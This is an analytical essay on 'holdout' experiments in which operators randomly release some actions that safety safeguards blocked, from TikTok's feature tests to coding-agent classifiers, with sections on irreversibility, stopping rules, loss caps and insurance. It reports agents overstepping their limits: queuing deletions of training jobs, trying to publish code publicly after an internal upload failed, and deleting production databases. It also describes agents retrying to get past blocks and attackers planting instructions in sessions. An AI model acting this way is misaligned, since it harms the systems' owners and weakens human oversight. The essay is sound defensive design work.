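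The size of the two groups also bears on equipoise. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* calls it odd that TikTok gave a new feature to 90% of users straight away, when companies usually begin with a small group, and suggests that TikTok already expected the change to help. That inference is reasonable but not certain, since a company might have other reasons to favour a quick launch. It is stronger for a pass-through holdout, because an operator that blocks 95% of flagged actions clearly thinks they should be blocked. To claim equipoise, the operator would have to show that informed outsiders disagree. According to Stanciuc, a former leader of a TikTok safety team thought the control group was too large and should have left out minors.

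*TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes a court filing in which TikTok confirmed that its tests may leave some users with "the original experience" but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. The denial holds if the control group is compared with its own situation before the change, but if the change worked, those users were less safe than the other 90%. Freedman's duty concerns the best treatment available, so a doctor can't meet it by leaving patients no sicker than they were. TikTok's defence is even weaker for a pass-through holdout, which removes a protection that people already had.

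### The placebo allegations

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 and added allegations about its tests in August 2026. A judge unsealed them on October 7. As Jones (2026) reported in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, one set of allegations concerns Algo Refresh, a tool that lets users reset their recommendations, often to get away from upsetting content. According to the complaint, TikTok gave thousands of those users, including children, a version that did nothing, and they believed it had reset their feeds. TikTok allegedly ran these tests repeatedly in 2023 to see how the feature affected time on the site and advertising revenue.

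If the allegations are true, these tests were smaller than the one in 2021 but deceived people more directly. The users had asked for help, and TikTok led them to think they had received it, so they had less reason to look for another way out. Patients in a placebo trial agree in advance that they may receive a placebo. The complaint also quotes a TikTok product manager who objected that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that", but the tests went ahead.

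| | Meta's enforcement holdout | TikTok's 2021 test | TikTok's alleged placebo tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection withheld | Prompt action on content that breaks the rules | Fewer runs of similar, potentially harmful videos | A working reset of recommendations |
| Scale | A "small subset" of violating content | About 15 million US users | Thousands of users who asked for the reset |
| Duration | At most 7 days per item | Up to a year | Repeated tests in 2023 |
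| Highest-risk cases | Severe violations excluded | Minors included | Minors included |
| Main measurement | How well enforcement works | Effect on engagement | Time on site and advertising revenue |

TikTok has broadly denied New York's claims and said that most companies test new features this way. The case was still pending in October 2026 and is separate from the large group of similar lawsuits that courts have combined. TikTok settled with Alabama in September for up to $300 million. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) reports that $183.8 million of this depends on enough other attorneys general settling too. A court relied on Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, to dismiss a suit by the boy's parents. An appeal was pending in August.

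The senators gave TikTok until September 1 to answer 13 questions, including whether it had considered leaving minors out and whether it had assessed the risks beforehand. They also argued for their Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. A Senate committee approved the bill in August. In *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, however, Reddick (2026) judged it unlikely to pass in the current session because the House and Senate disagree about the reasonable-care requirement.

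### What Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires

In the United States, federal rules on human-subjects research mainly bind studies that the government funds or regulates, so a private company's product test usually needs no ethics review. In the European Union, Article 60 of the AI Act covers real-world tests of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. To run such a test outside a regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme), a provider must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval.

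The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months, and may be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent after learning the test's aims, its duration and their right to refuse, and they may leave at any time without giving a reason. Some law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement. The provider must protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability, and qualified staff must oversee the test. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test. The provider is liable for damage under ordinary law.

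The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and under its timetable Article 60 has applied since August 2, 2026. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems, but not Article 60, which covers real-world testing.

Few of the holdouts discussed so far would fall under Article 60. Annex III does not list coding agents as such, and its entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The article also covers tests run before a system goes on the market, whereas a holdout normally runs on a live product. It requires consent from test participants, but it is unclear whether they include a colleague who only shares a server.

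Its conditions are still a useful standard for operators outside its scope. Meta's holdout has a short time limit but no individual consent. TikTok's 2021 test had neither consent nor protection for minors, and a year-long test would have required an extension. For agents, reversibility is the strictest condition, because an operator would need to know before releasing each action that it could undo the effects.

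### Questions for a reviewer

Someone outside the team that runs the safeguard should review a proposed holdout and have the authority to refuse it. Five questions cover most of what the reviewer needs to settle.

1. **What decision will the result change?** The operator should write down the decision, the result that would alter it, and the outcomes it will record. If engagement or revenue is among those outcomes, the reviewer should ask why a test of prevented harm needs it.

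2. **Who would let these actions run?** The answer should name people outside the company or at least outside the team, and explain their reasons. If they disagree only because they lack a fact that someone could look up, the operator should look it up.

3. **Whom could a released action affect, and which of them have agreed?** The list has to include people who share the affected systems. If the operator can't draw up the list for some type of action, it can't claim their consent and should keep blocking that type.

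4. **Who bears the loss?** The operator should commit to paying before the first release and should have a way to find the people it owes, since someone who doesn't know about the holdout won't submit a claim. How to cap and insure those losses is a matter for the design of the test.

5. **When does it stop?** Besides an end date, the test needs a rule for stopping once the uncertainty has gone. Suppose the experts accepted a group of actions because they thought about one in 100 was harmful, and four of the first 20 releases caused damage. If they had been right, chance would produce a result that bad less than once in 20,000 tries, so the operator should stop releasing that group. It also has to allow for slow outcomes. If damage takes 60 days to appear and the operator releases ten actions a day, another 600 will have run before it learns what today's releases did.

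## Why irreversible harms rule out random release

A rule for stopping a holdout after several releases cause damage helps only if the operator can tolerate the first few. Some agent actions, such as publishing a company's source code or deleting the only copy of a customer database, could be disastrous the first time one is released. Nobody can undo such a loss or fully compensate the people it hurts, and the expected loss can exceed anything the operator could gain from the result. Because such disasters are rare, a small holdout will probably not include one, so the operator takes the risk and learns almost nothing about it.

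### A holdout of 265 releases

Suppose an operator releases 265 flagged actions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000 per release, or $13.25 million in total. The chance that none of the releases causes a loss is 0.999^265, or about 77%. The operator will therefore most likely see no losses, and may take that as evidence that the safeguard was blocking harmless actions.

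A clean record supports a much weaker conclusion. If each release has a chance r of disaster, the chance of n releases without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n.

This is called the rule of three, and it works well when n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) used it to caution surgeons about early reports on keyhole surgery. None of the reports included a major blood vessel injury that caused a patient to lose a limb or die, but the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

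If the true disaster rate is 1 in 1,000, then 265 releases without a disaster give an upper limit on the rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true value. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would require 3,000 releases without a disaster, but the operator should expect three disasters in that many releases, at a total cost of $150 million.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which describes how drug-safety staff use the rule, notes that the rule can make side effects that never appeared in a trial look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends starting from what is already known. Suppose experts put the risk at 1 in 1,000, with about the confidence they would have after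 seeing one disaster in 1,000 similar actions. After 265 clean releases, their estimate should fall to 1 in 1,265. If one of those releases had ended in disaster, it should rise to about 1 in 630.

Neither estimate would change whether the operator should keep blocking these actions. If a mistaken block costs $5 and a disaster costs $50 million, blocking is the better choice whenever the chance of disaster is above one in 10 million. A holdout would need about 30 million releases without a disaster to show that the risk is lower than that.

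A dollar figure also doesn't show whether a loss can be reversed or absorbed. In payment fraud, a processor can repay a merchant for an $80 loss, and its own losses will average out over thousands of releases. But money can't make a leaked medical record private again, and a company that loses its only customer database may not survive long enough for its losses to average out.

### The economics of waiting

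Economists have studied a similar choice in environmental policy. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restated the argument with a simple model in which the owner of wild land can develop it now or later, but can't reverse the development.

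Suppose developing now earns $1 million immediately, and the later effects are equally likely to be a gain of $10 million or a loss of $8 million. Developing now is worth $2 million on average, while waiting and then developing regardless is worth only $1 million, so starting now is better if the owner learns nothing by waiting. An owner who will find out in the meantime which outcome to expect can develop only in the good case, which makes waiting worth $5 million on average. The chance to learn adds $4 million to the value of waiting, and economists call this addition quasi-option value. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

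Blocking an agent's action is like waiting. An engineer can review a blocked deletion tomorrow and then allow it, but can't undo a completed one. Waiting can occasionally do permanent harm too. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where damage accumulates while governments wait for better science. Similarly, if an agent proposes to shut down a server that is leaking data, blocking it could be more dangerous than allowing it. A person should then decide quickly, because a random draw wouldn't account for the urgency.

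This argument does not prohibit every irreversible action. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, which people should then weigh against the costs. Fisher and Hanemann concede that the case for some development becomes stronger when only development can produce the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field is worth exploiting. This concession favours holdouts, because the operator likewise sees the outcome of an action only if it runs.

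They argue that how much this matters depends on whether the information can be obtained only through development, and on how much development that takes. An operator can often learn most of what it needs to know about a destructive command by inspecting the target, testing the backup or running the command in a replica environment, an isolated copy of the systems involved. A few wells may also be enough to find oil, whereas hundreds of releases provide very little information about a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

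### Learning when one error is final

Most software that learns from experience does so by trial and error, which assumes that later successes can make up for early mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a learner goes through a series of rounds and in each one either acts or asks a mentor what to do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The learner's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, not their average.

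In the example above, each release has a 99.9% chance of being safe, but the chance that all 265 are safe is only 77%. If the operator repeated the holdout every quarter for three years, the chance of avoiding disaster throughout would be about 4%.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell first prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks for help in an ever smaller share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor could always have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many groups, chosen so that advice about one group doesn't help with the others. A learner that seldom asks never gets advice about most groups, so it has to guess, and it guesses wrong a fixed fraction of the time. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over many rounds the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls towards zero.

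The result is much better if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn by standard methods, and advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The learner can then rely mainly on what it has learned and ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Over time it becomes almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to learners that must also perform well. Its "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why this is difficult. One untried action leads to permanently high rewards and another to permanently low ones, and a learner without help can tell them apart only by trying one, after which it can't go back.

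These theorems are about learning agents, but an operator that releases actions to see what happens is also learning by trial and error. The operator can do the equivalent of asking a mentor by showing the flagged action to an engineer who knows the system. The engineer can say whether to let the action run, but not what a blocked action would have done, so expert review can prevent a disaster but doesn't measure how much harm the safeguard prevents.

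### Sorting actions before the draw

To keep irreversible actions out of a holdout, the operator has to identify them before making any random draw. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method from a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. The developer labels each type of action as always irreversible (such as uploading a file), maybe irreversible (clicking a button) or never irreversible (scrolling a page). The system asks the user to approve "always" actions and runs "never" actions automatically. For "maybe" actions, a language model judges whether the user needs to approve.

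In a holdout, everything labelled "always" would stay blocked. Few actions labelled "never" would be flagged, so the judge would mostly be assessing the "maybe" group, and any action it cannot classify confidently should stay blocked. Even an accurate judge would leave some risk. If it mistakenly cleared one in 100 dangerous actions, the expected loss in the example would fall from $50,000 per flagged action to $500, still a hundred times the $5 cost of a mistaken block.

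The judge also needs a strict definition of reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if another action exactly cancels its effect, and compensable if a follow-up can produce an acceptable state but can't exactly cancel the effect. Refunding a customer after wrongly cancelling their flight is compensation, because the customer may still miss a wedding. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) warns that compensable actions can still do serious harm before any compensation arrives. A holdout should therefore treat an action as reversible only if the operator can fully undo its effects, including those on other people, within a stated time and cost.

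Software can make more actions reversible by saving a copy of whatever the agent is about to change. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes doing this before every destructive action. It works for files and databases that the system controls, but Fokou acknowledges that it may not work for sent emails, published messages or requests to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for those. The copies also expire. Fokou's implementation keeps 100 by default, for up to 30 days, so an agent that overwrites 100 files in an afternoon could cause a copy saved that morning to be deleted. An operator would have to keep the copies for longer than it takes to discover damage.

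Another system, *POLAR* (2026), plans recovery steps in advance so that someone can inspect them before approving the action. A holdout could require that these steps exist and have been tested before it releases an action.

The operator also needs a measure of severity, because reversibility doesn't show how large a loss would be. Anthropic graded real Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because it is fully reversible and stays within the local workspace. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. Leaking all of a company's source code scores 10 because the harm is irreversible and company-wide.

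Anthropic's graders reviewed sessions that had already taken place. A holdout needs the grade before the action runs, so the grade should be based on the worst plausible outcome. Anthropic's scale also combines size and permanence in one number, so a middling score could mean either a large, repairable loss or a small, permanent one. Separate grades would be clearer. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades reversibility separately from scope (whether the effect reaches other people or shared systems) and privilege (whether the action gives someone lasting access).

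### A command that reaches 2,000 pods

The mass process kill that auto mode stopped at Anthropic shows why labeling actions by command type isn't enough. Stopping a process is often harmless because someone can restart it, but here the agent had also queued deletions of training jobs.

The loss would have depended on whether the jobs had saved their progress, which Anthropic doesn't disclose. Suppose the jobs used 500 GPUs at $3 an hour each. If every job had last saved its progress 12 hours earlier and the saved files survived, repeating the lost work would cost $18,000. If the jobs were part of a three-week run and the deletions also removed its saved files, repeating the run would cost $756,000 and take another three weeks. Someone reading only the command couldn't tell which loss to expect.

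The incident also shows that limiting the number of releases in a holdout doesn't limit how much each one can affect. A 1% release probability limits how many commands run, but releasing this one would have affected as many pods as releasing 2,000 commands that each stopped the processes on one pod.

### Secrets, messages, backups and combined steps

Changing a leaked password prevents further use of it, but doesn't retrieve anything that someone copied while it still worked. A company can't change its source code or its customers' medical histories after a leak. In another incident that Anthropic reports, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked it. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the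 command personally. The destination matters more than the command, since the same upload of code can be routine or a leak depending on whether the repository is private.

A sent message is irreversible in a different way, because even if the sender can delete it or post a correction, someone may already have read it and acted on it. A mistaken note to a colleague usually does little damage, but a mistaken notice to investors could move a share price within minutes.

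According to *Can You Undo It?*, whether saved data makes an action reversible depends on guarantees about the system where the action runs. A file's backup may be incomplete, out of date or stored on the disk that the agent is about to erase, so deleting the file may be permanent even if a backup exists. An operator that has never restored anything from a backup doesn't know whether it works, and shouldn't use a random release to find out. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, auto mode's classifier now receives the state of the repository, which shows what the command would erase. A holdout would need the same information plus a recent, successful test of the backup.

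Some sequences of actions do permanent harm even though each step looks harmless. Fokou gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords, writes them into a web address and requests that address, sending the passwords to an outsider. Similarly, an agent might delete a database and then, in an unrelated clean-up, delete the backup that made the first deletion reversible.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance framework for military AI agents, scores each action's irreversibility from 0 to 1. Once the running total reaches a limit, the agent must stop until a human authorizes it to continue. This would catch many small permanent effects that add up. It is weaker against the password leak, because reading data scores zero even when it makes the next step dangerous. Someone has to assess a flagged action together with what the agent has already done and what it could do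 next.

### What to keep blocked

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classifies agents' actions partly by how hard they are to undo. It lists drafts as fully reversible, code merges as semi-reversible, and wire transfers, regulatory filings and production deployments as irreversible. An operator needs a similar list for its own systems before it runs a holdout. It should exclude at least the following actions from random release.

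| Keep blocked | Reason |
|---|---|
| Sending data, code or passwords outside the organization | Nobody can retrieve every copy |
| Publishing posts, sending messages or submitting official filings | People may act on them, and filings have legal effect |
| Wire transfers and other final payments | No chargeback is available |
| Deleting or overwriting data without a recently tested backup | Recovery may fail |
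| Deploying to production or changing access rights | Other people depend on the system, and someone may misuse new access before it ends |
| Creating other agents or giving them credentials | The first action doesn't limit what follows |
| Bulk commands on shared systems | One release can do the damage of thousands |
| Actions whose worst outcome nobody can estimate | The operator can't limit or insure the loss |

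This list leaves out some actions that would do no harm, such as most messages to colleagues, so the operator loses some data. Allowing exceptions for trivial cases would recover that data, but someone would then have to identify trivial cases correctly every time.

### Existing misses and tiny probabilities

Randomly releasing a small share of blocked actions can substantially increase the number of harmful actions that run, even though the safeguard already misses some, because the actions it blocks are far more likely to be harmful than those it allows. In the earlier example with 10 harmful calls in 10,000, about one in six of the calls that auto mode blocks is harmful, compared with about one in 6,000 of those it allows. Releasing 5% of the blocked calls would increase the number of harmful calls that run by almost a quarter.

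Operators can also study harmful actions that the system has already missed, which causes no new harm. In sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, Anthropic looked for harmful actions that scored 7 or more and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found them in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those where users approved actions manually. Following up these cases would show how much damage such actions do, but the cases can't replace a holdout because they aren't a random sample of what auto mode blocks. For the remaining risk, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

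A tiny release probability would reduce the risk, but it would also reduce the information gained. Suppose the 265 releases came from 5,300 flagged actions with a release probability of 5%. Cutting the probability to 0.05% would reduce the expected number of releases to between two and three, and the expected loss to $132,500. After three releases without a disaster, the true rate of disaster could still be as high as 63%.

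The estimate of prevented harm would also be poor. At a release probability of 0.05%, each released action has to represent 2,000 flagged ones. The operator would estimate that the safeguard had prevented no disasters if none of the releases caused one, and 2,000 if one did. The true number in this example is about five. Lowering the probability further would make a disaster less likely, but the expected loss per release would still be $50,000.

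## Designing a capped, reversible and insured holdout for agent actions

A pass-through holdout can be reasonable for the flagged actions that remain once an operator has excluded irreversible ones. Their damage is repairable for a modest sum, as with deleting a branch that has a good copy elsewhere or restarting a test service. The holdout takes nine steps, and the operator should finish the first six before releasing any action. The order matters because a cap on losses depends on a tested undo, and nobody can sensibly agree to the holdout without knowing the cap and who pays.

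### A month with 4,000 flagged actions

Suppose a safeguard flags 4,000 eligible actions a month, each in a different session. The operator sorts them by risk score into three bands, all above the blocking threshold, and caps the loss from any one release at $500.

| Score band | Flagged actions | Release probability | Expected releases | Flagged actions per release | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
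| Low | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 10 | $100,000 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 4% | 60 | 25 | $30,000 |
| High | 500 | 1% | 5 | 100 | $2,500 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6.6% on average | 265 | | $132,500 |

One month would give a usable estimate for the low band. If about half of its 200 releases were harmful, the 95% margin of error on that share would be 7 percentage points. For the 60 releases in the middle band it would be 13 points, and the five in the high band would be too few for a useful estimate. After a year, the margins would be about 2 points for the low band, 4 for the middle and 13 for the high. Before starting, the operator should decide whether it can wait a year for a rough estimate for the high band. If not, it should leave that band out, especially as few outside experts would let those actions run.

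### Steps 1 and 2: exclude actions, then test the undo

The operator first removes every action on its exclusion list, such as wire transfers and bulk commands on shared systems. A random draw should also never override a rule that a customer has set. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who forbid recursive deletes, and a manager at Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

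The operator then tests and times the undo for each remaining type of action on a copy of the real system. The test should compare the whole system before the action and after the undo, because checking only the restored item can easily miss side effects. For example, deleting a branch on GitHub also closes any pull request open from it. Restoring the branch brings back its commits, but someone has to reopen the pull request.

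A few successful restorations are weak evidence that restoration is reliable. By the rule of three, 100 restorations without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 3%. At that rate, about eight restorations would fail if all 265 releases needed undoing. Automated tests on copies are easy to run, so the operator could run 1,000 of them, which would bring the expected failures below one if every test succeeded.

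### Step 3: cap the loss per action and in total

For a refund, the cap is an amount of money. For a technical command, the operator has to translate the cap into limits on what the command can change. At $80 an hour, a $500 cap covers about six hours of repair work. A dry run can list the files or branches that the command would change, and the operator can block the command if repairing all of them would take more than six hours. A temporary permission that covers only the listed items then prevents the command from changing anything else.

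The worst case of $132,500 depends on the cap, which is still an estimate. If one of the 265 releases caused $50,000 of damage and the rest cost $500 each, the total would be $182,000.

The operator also needs a limit on the total, because the number of releases varies. In 95% of months, there would be between about 234 and 296 releases. A limit of $150,000 covers 300 releases at the full $500, so the operator would run out of money before the end of the month in only about one month in 100.

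### Steps 4 and 5: name who pays and obtain agreement

When the deployer (the company whose staff use the agent) runs the holdout on its own systems, it learns the results and bears the loss. It should set the money aside before the first release and count employees' time as part of the loss, so that nobody makes up lost work in the evening or gets a poor review because the agent deleted a branch. If a vendor runs the holdout across many deployers, the vendor should pay, because it chose to release the actions and will use the results in its product. The log records which actions the draw released, so the people affected shouldn't have to prove fault.

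The deployer then agrees in writing and names the repositories and services that the holdout may affect. Users and others who share those systems learn what the holdout excludes, what losses it could cause them and how to claim for them. A user should be able to leave at any time and keep the normal safeguard. The operator must record who leaves, because the results will no longer apply to them.

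People can consent to a holdout without knowing which of their actions will be randomly released. When Anthropic tested how well people review permission requests, its 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Their consent was easier to justify than consent to a holdout, however, because the dangerous command never ran, even if they approved it.

### Step 6: fix the release probabilities

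The operator records the release probability for each band before the test begins and gives any later change a new version number and date. The probabilities fall as the score rises for the same reason as in payments. Releasing 6.6% of every band would also produce 265 releases, but about 33 of them, rather than five, would come from the high band.

If the safeguard gives no score, the operator can form the bands from the share of engineers who would block each type of action.

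### Step 7: draw once per session and log the result

If each attempt had a fresh 5% chance of release, an agent that kept trying up to Anthropic's limit of 20 denials in a session would get at least one action through with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Even three attempts, the limit on consecutive denials, would give an agent a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. At the low band's 10% chance per attempt, twenty attempts would give it an 88% chance.

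A fresh random draw on each retry would also bias the comparison. Agents that retry often would account for too many of the releases, and many released actions would come after several blocks, when the agent had already changed its approach.

The operator should therefore make only one draw per session, at the first eligible flagged action. The draw determines whether that action is blocked or released, and the safeguard blocks every later flagged action in either case. Unlike Stripe's session rule, this keeps the safeguard on after a release, but the holdout then measures only the first eligible flagged action in each session.

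An agent may also get a new draw by starting a new session or passing the work to a subagent. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes an insurance contract that limits an agent's total exposure and would not let new sessions, relabelled actions or proxy agents reset that total. A holdout needs the same rule for its draws, so the operator should tie each draw to the user's task and the affected system, and apply it to every agent working on that task.

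For each draw, the log records:

- the proposed action, its score and the reason it was eligible
- the release probability, the random number and the decision
- the versions of the agent, the safeguard and the release rules
- what the agent did next, and any damage, repair or payment.

The operator needs these records for blocked actions too.

### Hiding the draw from agents and attackers

A released action should look to the agent like any other approved action, with the same message and delay. If the agent can tell that an action was released at random, it may try harder after later blocks, and the holdout would no longer measure its ordinary behaviour. Coding agents read many files, so the release rules and the log must be on a system they can't access.

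Attackers have more to gain, because one who planted the same malicious instruction in 500 sessions would expect about 50 successes at a release probability of 10% and five at 1%. Limiting each session to one draw doesn't prevent this, because each victim has a separate session. The operator should exclude from the holdout any action that shows signs of planted instructions, and pause the holdout if similar flagged actions suddenly appear in many sessions. It should also keep the boundaries between bands private until the test ends and use random numbers that outsiders can't predict.

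### Step 8: watch each release for long enough

A person or an automatic monitor should check the affected system within minutes of a release, so that repair can begin before other people build on the damage. The operator then has to wait for damage that nobody noticed at first, and can base the length of this observation period on how long past mistakes took to surface. If 95% surfaced within 30 days, a 30-day period would miss about one harmful release in 20.

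A longer period catches more damage but requires a larger reserve, because the operator must hold $500 for each release until its period ends. At 265 releases a month, the reserve is about $132,500 for a 30-day period and about $265,000 for a 60-day period. The saved copies must also outlast the period, so Fokou's 30-day limit would be too short for either.

Blocked sessions need the same checks as released ones, over the same period. Otherwise the operator will find more damage after releases because it looked harder there. Checking all 3,735 blocked sessions would take a lot of work, but a random sample of a few hundred would be enough. The people who assess the damage shouldn't know which actions ran.

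Quick repair also hides part of the harm. If a monitor restores a deleted branch after ten minutes, nobody learns how much harm its loss would have done over a month. The log should include the measured cost of the repair and, separately, an engineer's estimate of the harm it prevented.

### Step 9: stop when a limit is reached

The operator should stop all releases when payments and reserves together reach $150,000, when one release costs more than $500, when an undo fails, or when damage reaches someone outside the group that agreed. A broken cap or a failed undo is the most urgent of these problems, even if the sum is small, because it shows the operator misjudged what it was releasing. If the monitor or the log stops working, the safeguard should go back to blocking everything without waiting for a person to decide.

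After a stop, the release probability is zero, so analysts must leave out actions that the safeguard flagged from then on. A test that stops because of a run of damage also tends to exaggerate the harm, just as medical trials that stop early for good results tend to exaggerate the benefit.

### How much agent activity a holdout needs

Trębacz and colleagues counted 7 denials per 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot. At that rate, 4,000 flagged actions would require about 5.7 million agent actions a month, or about 11.4 million if only half of the flagged actions were eligible.

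At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of the session transcripts that one team analysed included a denial, according to Vorwerck. One engineer on the team had started 2,425 sessions since December, or about 300 a month. At the 10% rate, that would produce about 30 sessions with a denial a month. Reaching 4,000 in a month would take more than 130 engineers who used the agent that much, even if every denial were eligible.

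A company with 20 such engineers would get about 40 releases a month and need nearly seven months to reach 265, while a company with five would need more than two years. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the classifier, as Anthropic did within months for auto mode, so the result would apply to a mixture of old safeguards.

A small deployer could raise its release probabilities, but that would switch off much of its protection. It could also join a holdout that a vendor runs across many customers, if they all define harm the same way. The pooled result might still be wrong for a company with unusual systems. A deployer that can do neither should not run a holdout.

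### What current insurance covers

An operator can pay for $500 mistakes from a reserve, but it may want insurance against a released action whose loss exceeds the cap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes first-party losses, in which an agent damages the policyholder's own systems, from liability, in which it harms someone else who then sues. A holdout could cause either, since a released action might delete the deployer's own files, a first-party loss, or restart a service that a customer depends on, which could lead to a claim.

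When an AI agent causes a loss, it is often unclear which insurance policy would pay. Salangsang (2026) raises this question in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, about a coding agent that deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026. Most AI risk currently falls under what Trout and colleagues call silent coverage, meaning older policies that don't mention AI but may cover it anyway. Insurers are now removing some of this coverage by excluding AI. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies.

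| Policy | Position on AI agents | Problem for a released action |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Insurers can add standard exclusions for generative AI | The definition of generative AI includes systems that produce code |
| Cyber | Many policies don't mention agents, and insurers are revising the wording | Most expect a security event, such as unauthorized access |
| Professional or technology errors | Often silent, but some insurers exclude AI altogether | Mainly pays claims by clients, not the deployer's own losses |
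| AI-specific | Limits reach $50 million | May exclude failures of the underlying model |

The standard general liability exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. Their definition of generative AI, given in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, is broad enough to include a coding agent. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes broader exclusions from some insurers, which remove all cover if AI use or development is involved.

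Cyber policies are difficult to apply here because no intruder breaks in when an operator releases its own agent's command. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording.

Advertised cover is also only a rough guide to what a policy covers. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat. Where they found a public position, 52.7% of the entries claimed cover, 27.5% were silent or ambiguous and 19.7% were exclusions. They based these figures on public materials such as marketing, and expect fewer entries would count as cover if someone read the contracts.

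### Whether an insurer would cover a deliberate release

Leung and colleagues set six conditions for an insurable risk, including that the loss is random and that it doesn't come from an intentional act. A holdout meets the first fairly well, because the operator doesn't know which actions the draw will select or whether they will do damage. On the second, the operator doesn't want damage, but it intends to release the actions and expects some of them to be harmful, so a policy's exclusion for expected or intended damage could apply.

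Ordinary losses are a poor fit for insurance because the operator would save money by paying for them itself. If one release in ten causes $200 of damage, for an expected cost of $5,300 a month, an insurer that wanted to keep 30% of the premium would charge about $7,600.

Losses from a broken cap are easier to insure because they are rare and the operator has tried to prevent them. If one release in 10,000 broke the cap and cost $100,000, the expected loss would be $2,650 a month and the premium about $3,800. The operator could pay the first $500 of any loss and the insurer the rest, up to a limit.

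An insurer would have to know about the holdout before agreeing to cover it. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask about safeguards, human oversight and evidence that changes can be rolled back, and they note that applicants often answer such questionnaires incorrectly. An operator that says it blocks dangerous commands, but doesn't mention that it releases some at random, may give the insurer grounds to reject a claim. The policy should name the holdout and fix its release probabilities, caps and stopping rules, because otherwise the operator could release more commands once the insurer was covering the losses.

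The policy should also state whether several releases count as one loss. If the deductible is $10,000 per loss and each release counts separately, the insurer pays nothing for 265 losses of $500. If they count as one loss because they came from one decision, the insurer might owe $122,500. Trout and colleagues warn that these clauses are notoriously hard to interpret. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

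One company could in principle both block agents' actions and pay for the losses they cause. Harbor, a startup described in Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), wants to monitor a customer's agents, block their bad calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Such a company would have a strong reason to find out which blocks prevent losses, and it would pay for its own experiments.

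### Pricing each action against a safe default

Chen proposes charging for each agent action before it runs instead of relying on an annual policy. The contract names a safe default for every type of action. For example, the default for sending an email is to save a draft, and for deleting a database table it is to record the proposed deletion. The charge, which Chen calls a toll, is

toll = risk if the action runs − risk if the safe default runs instead.

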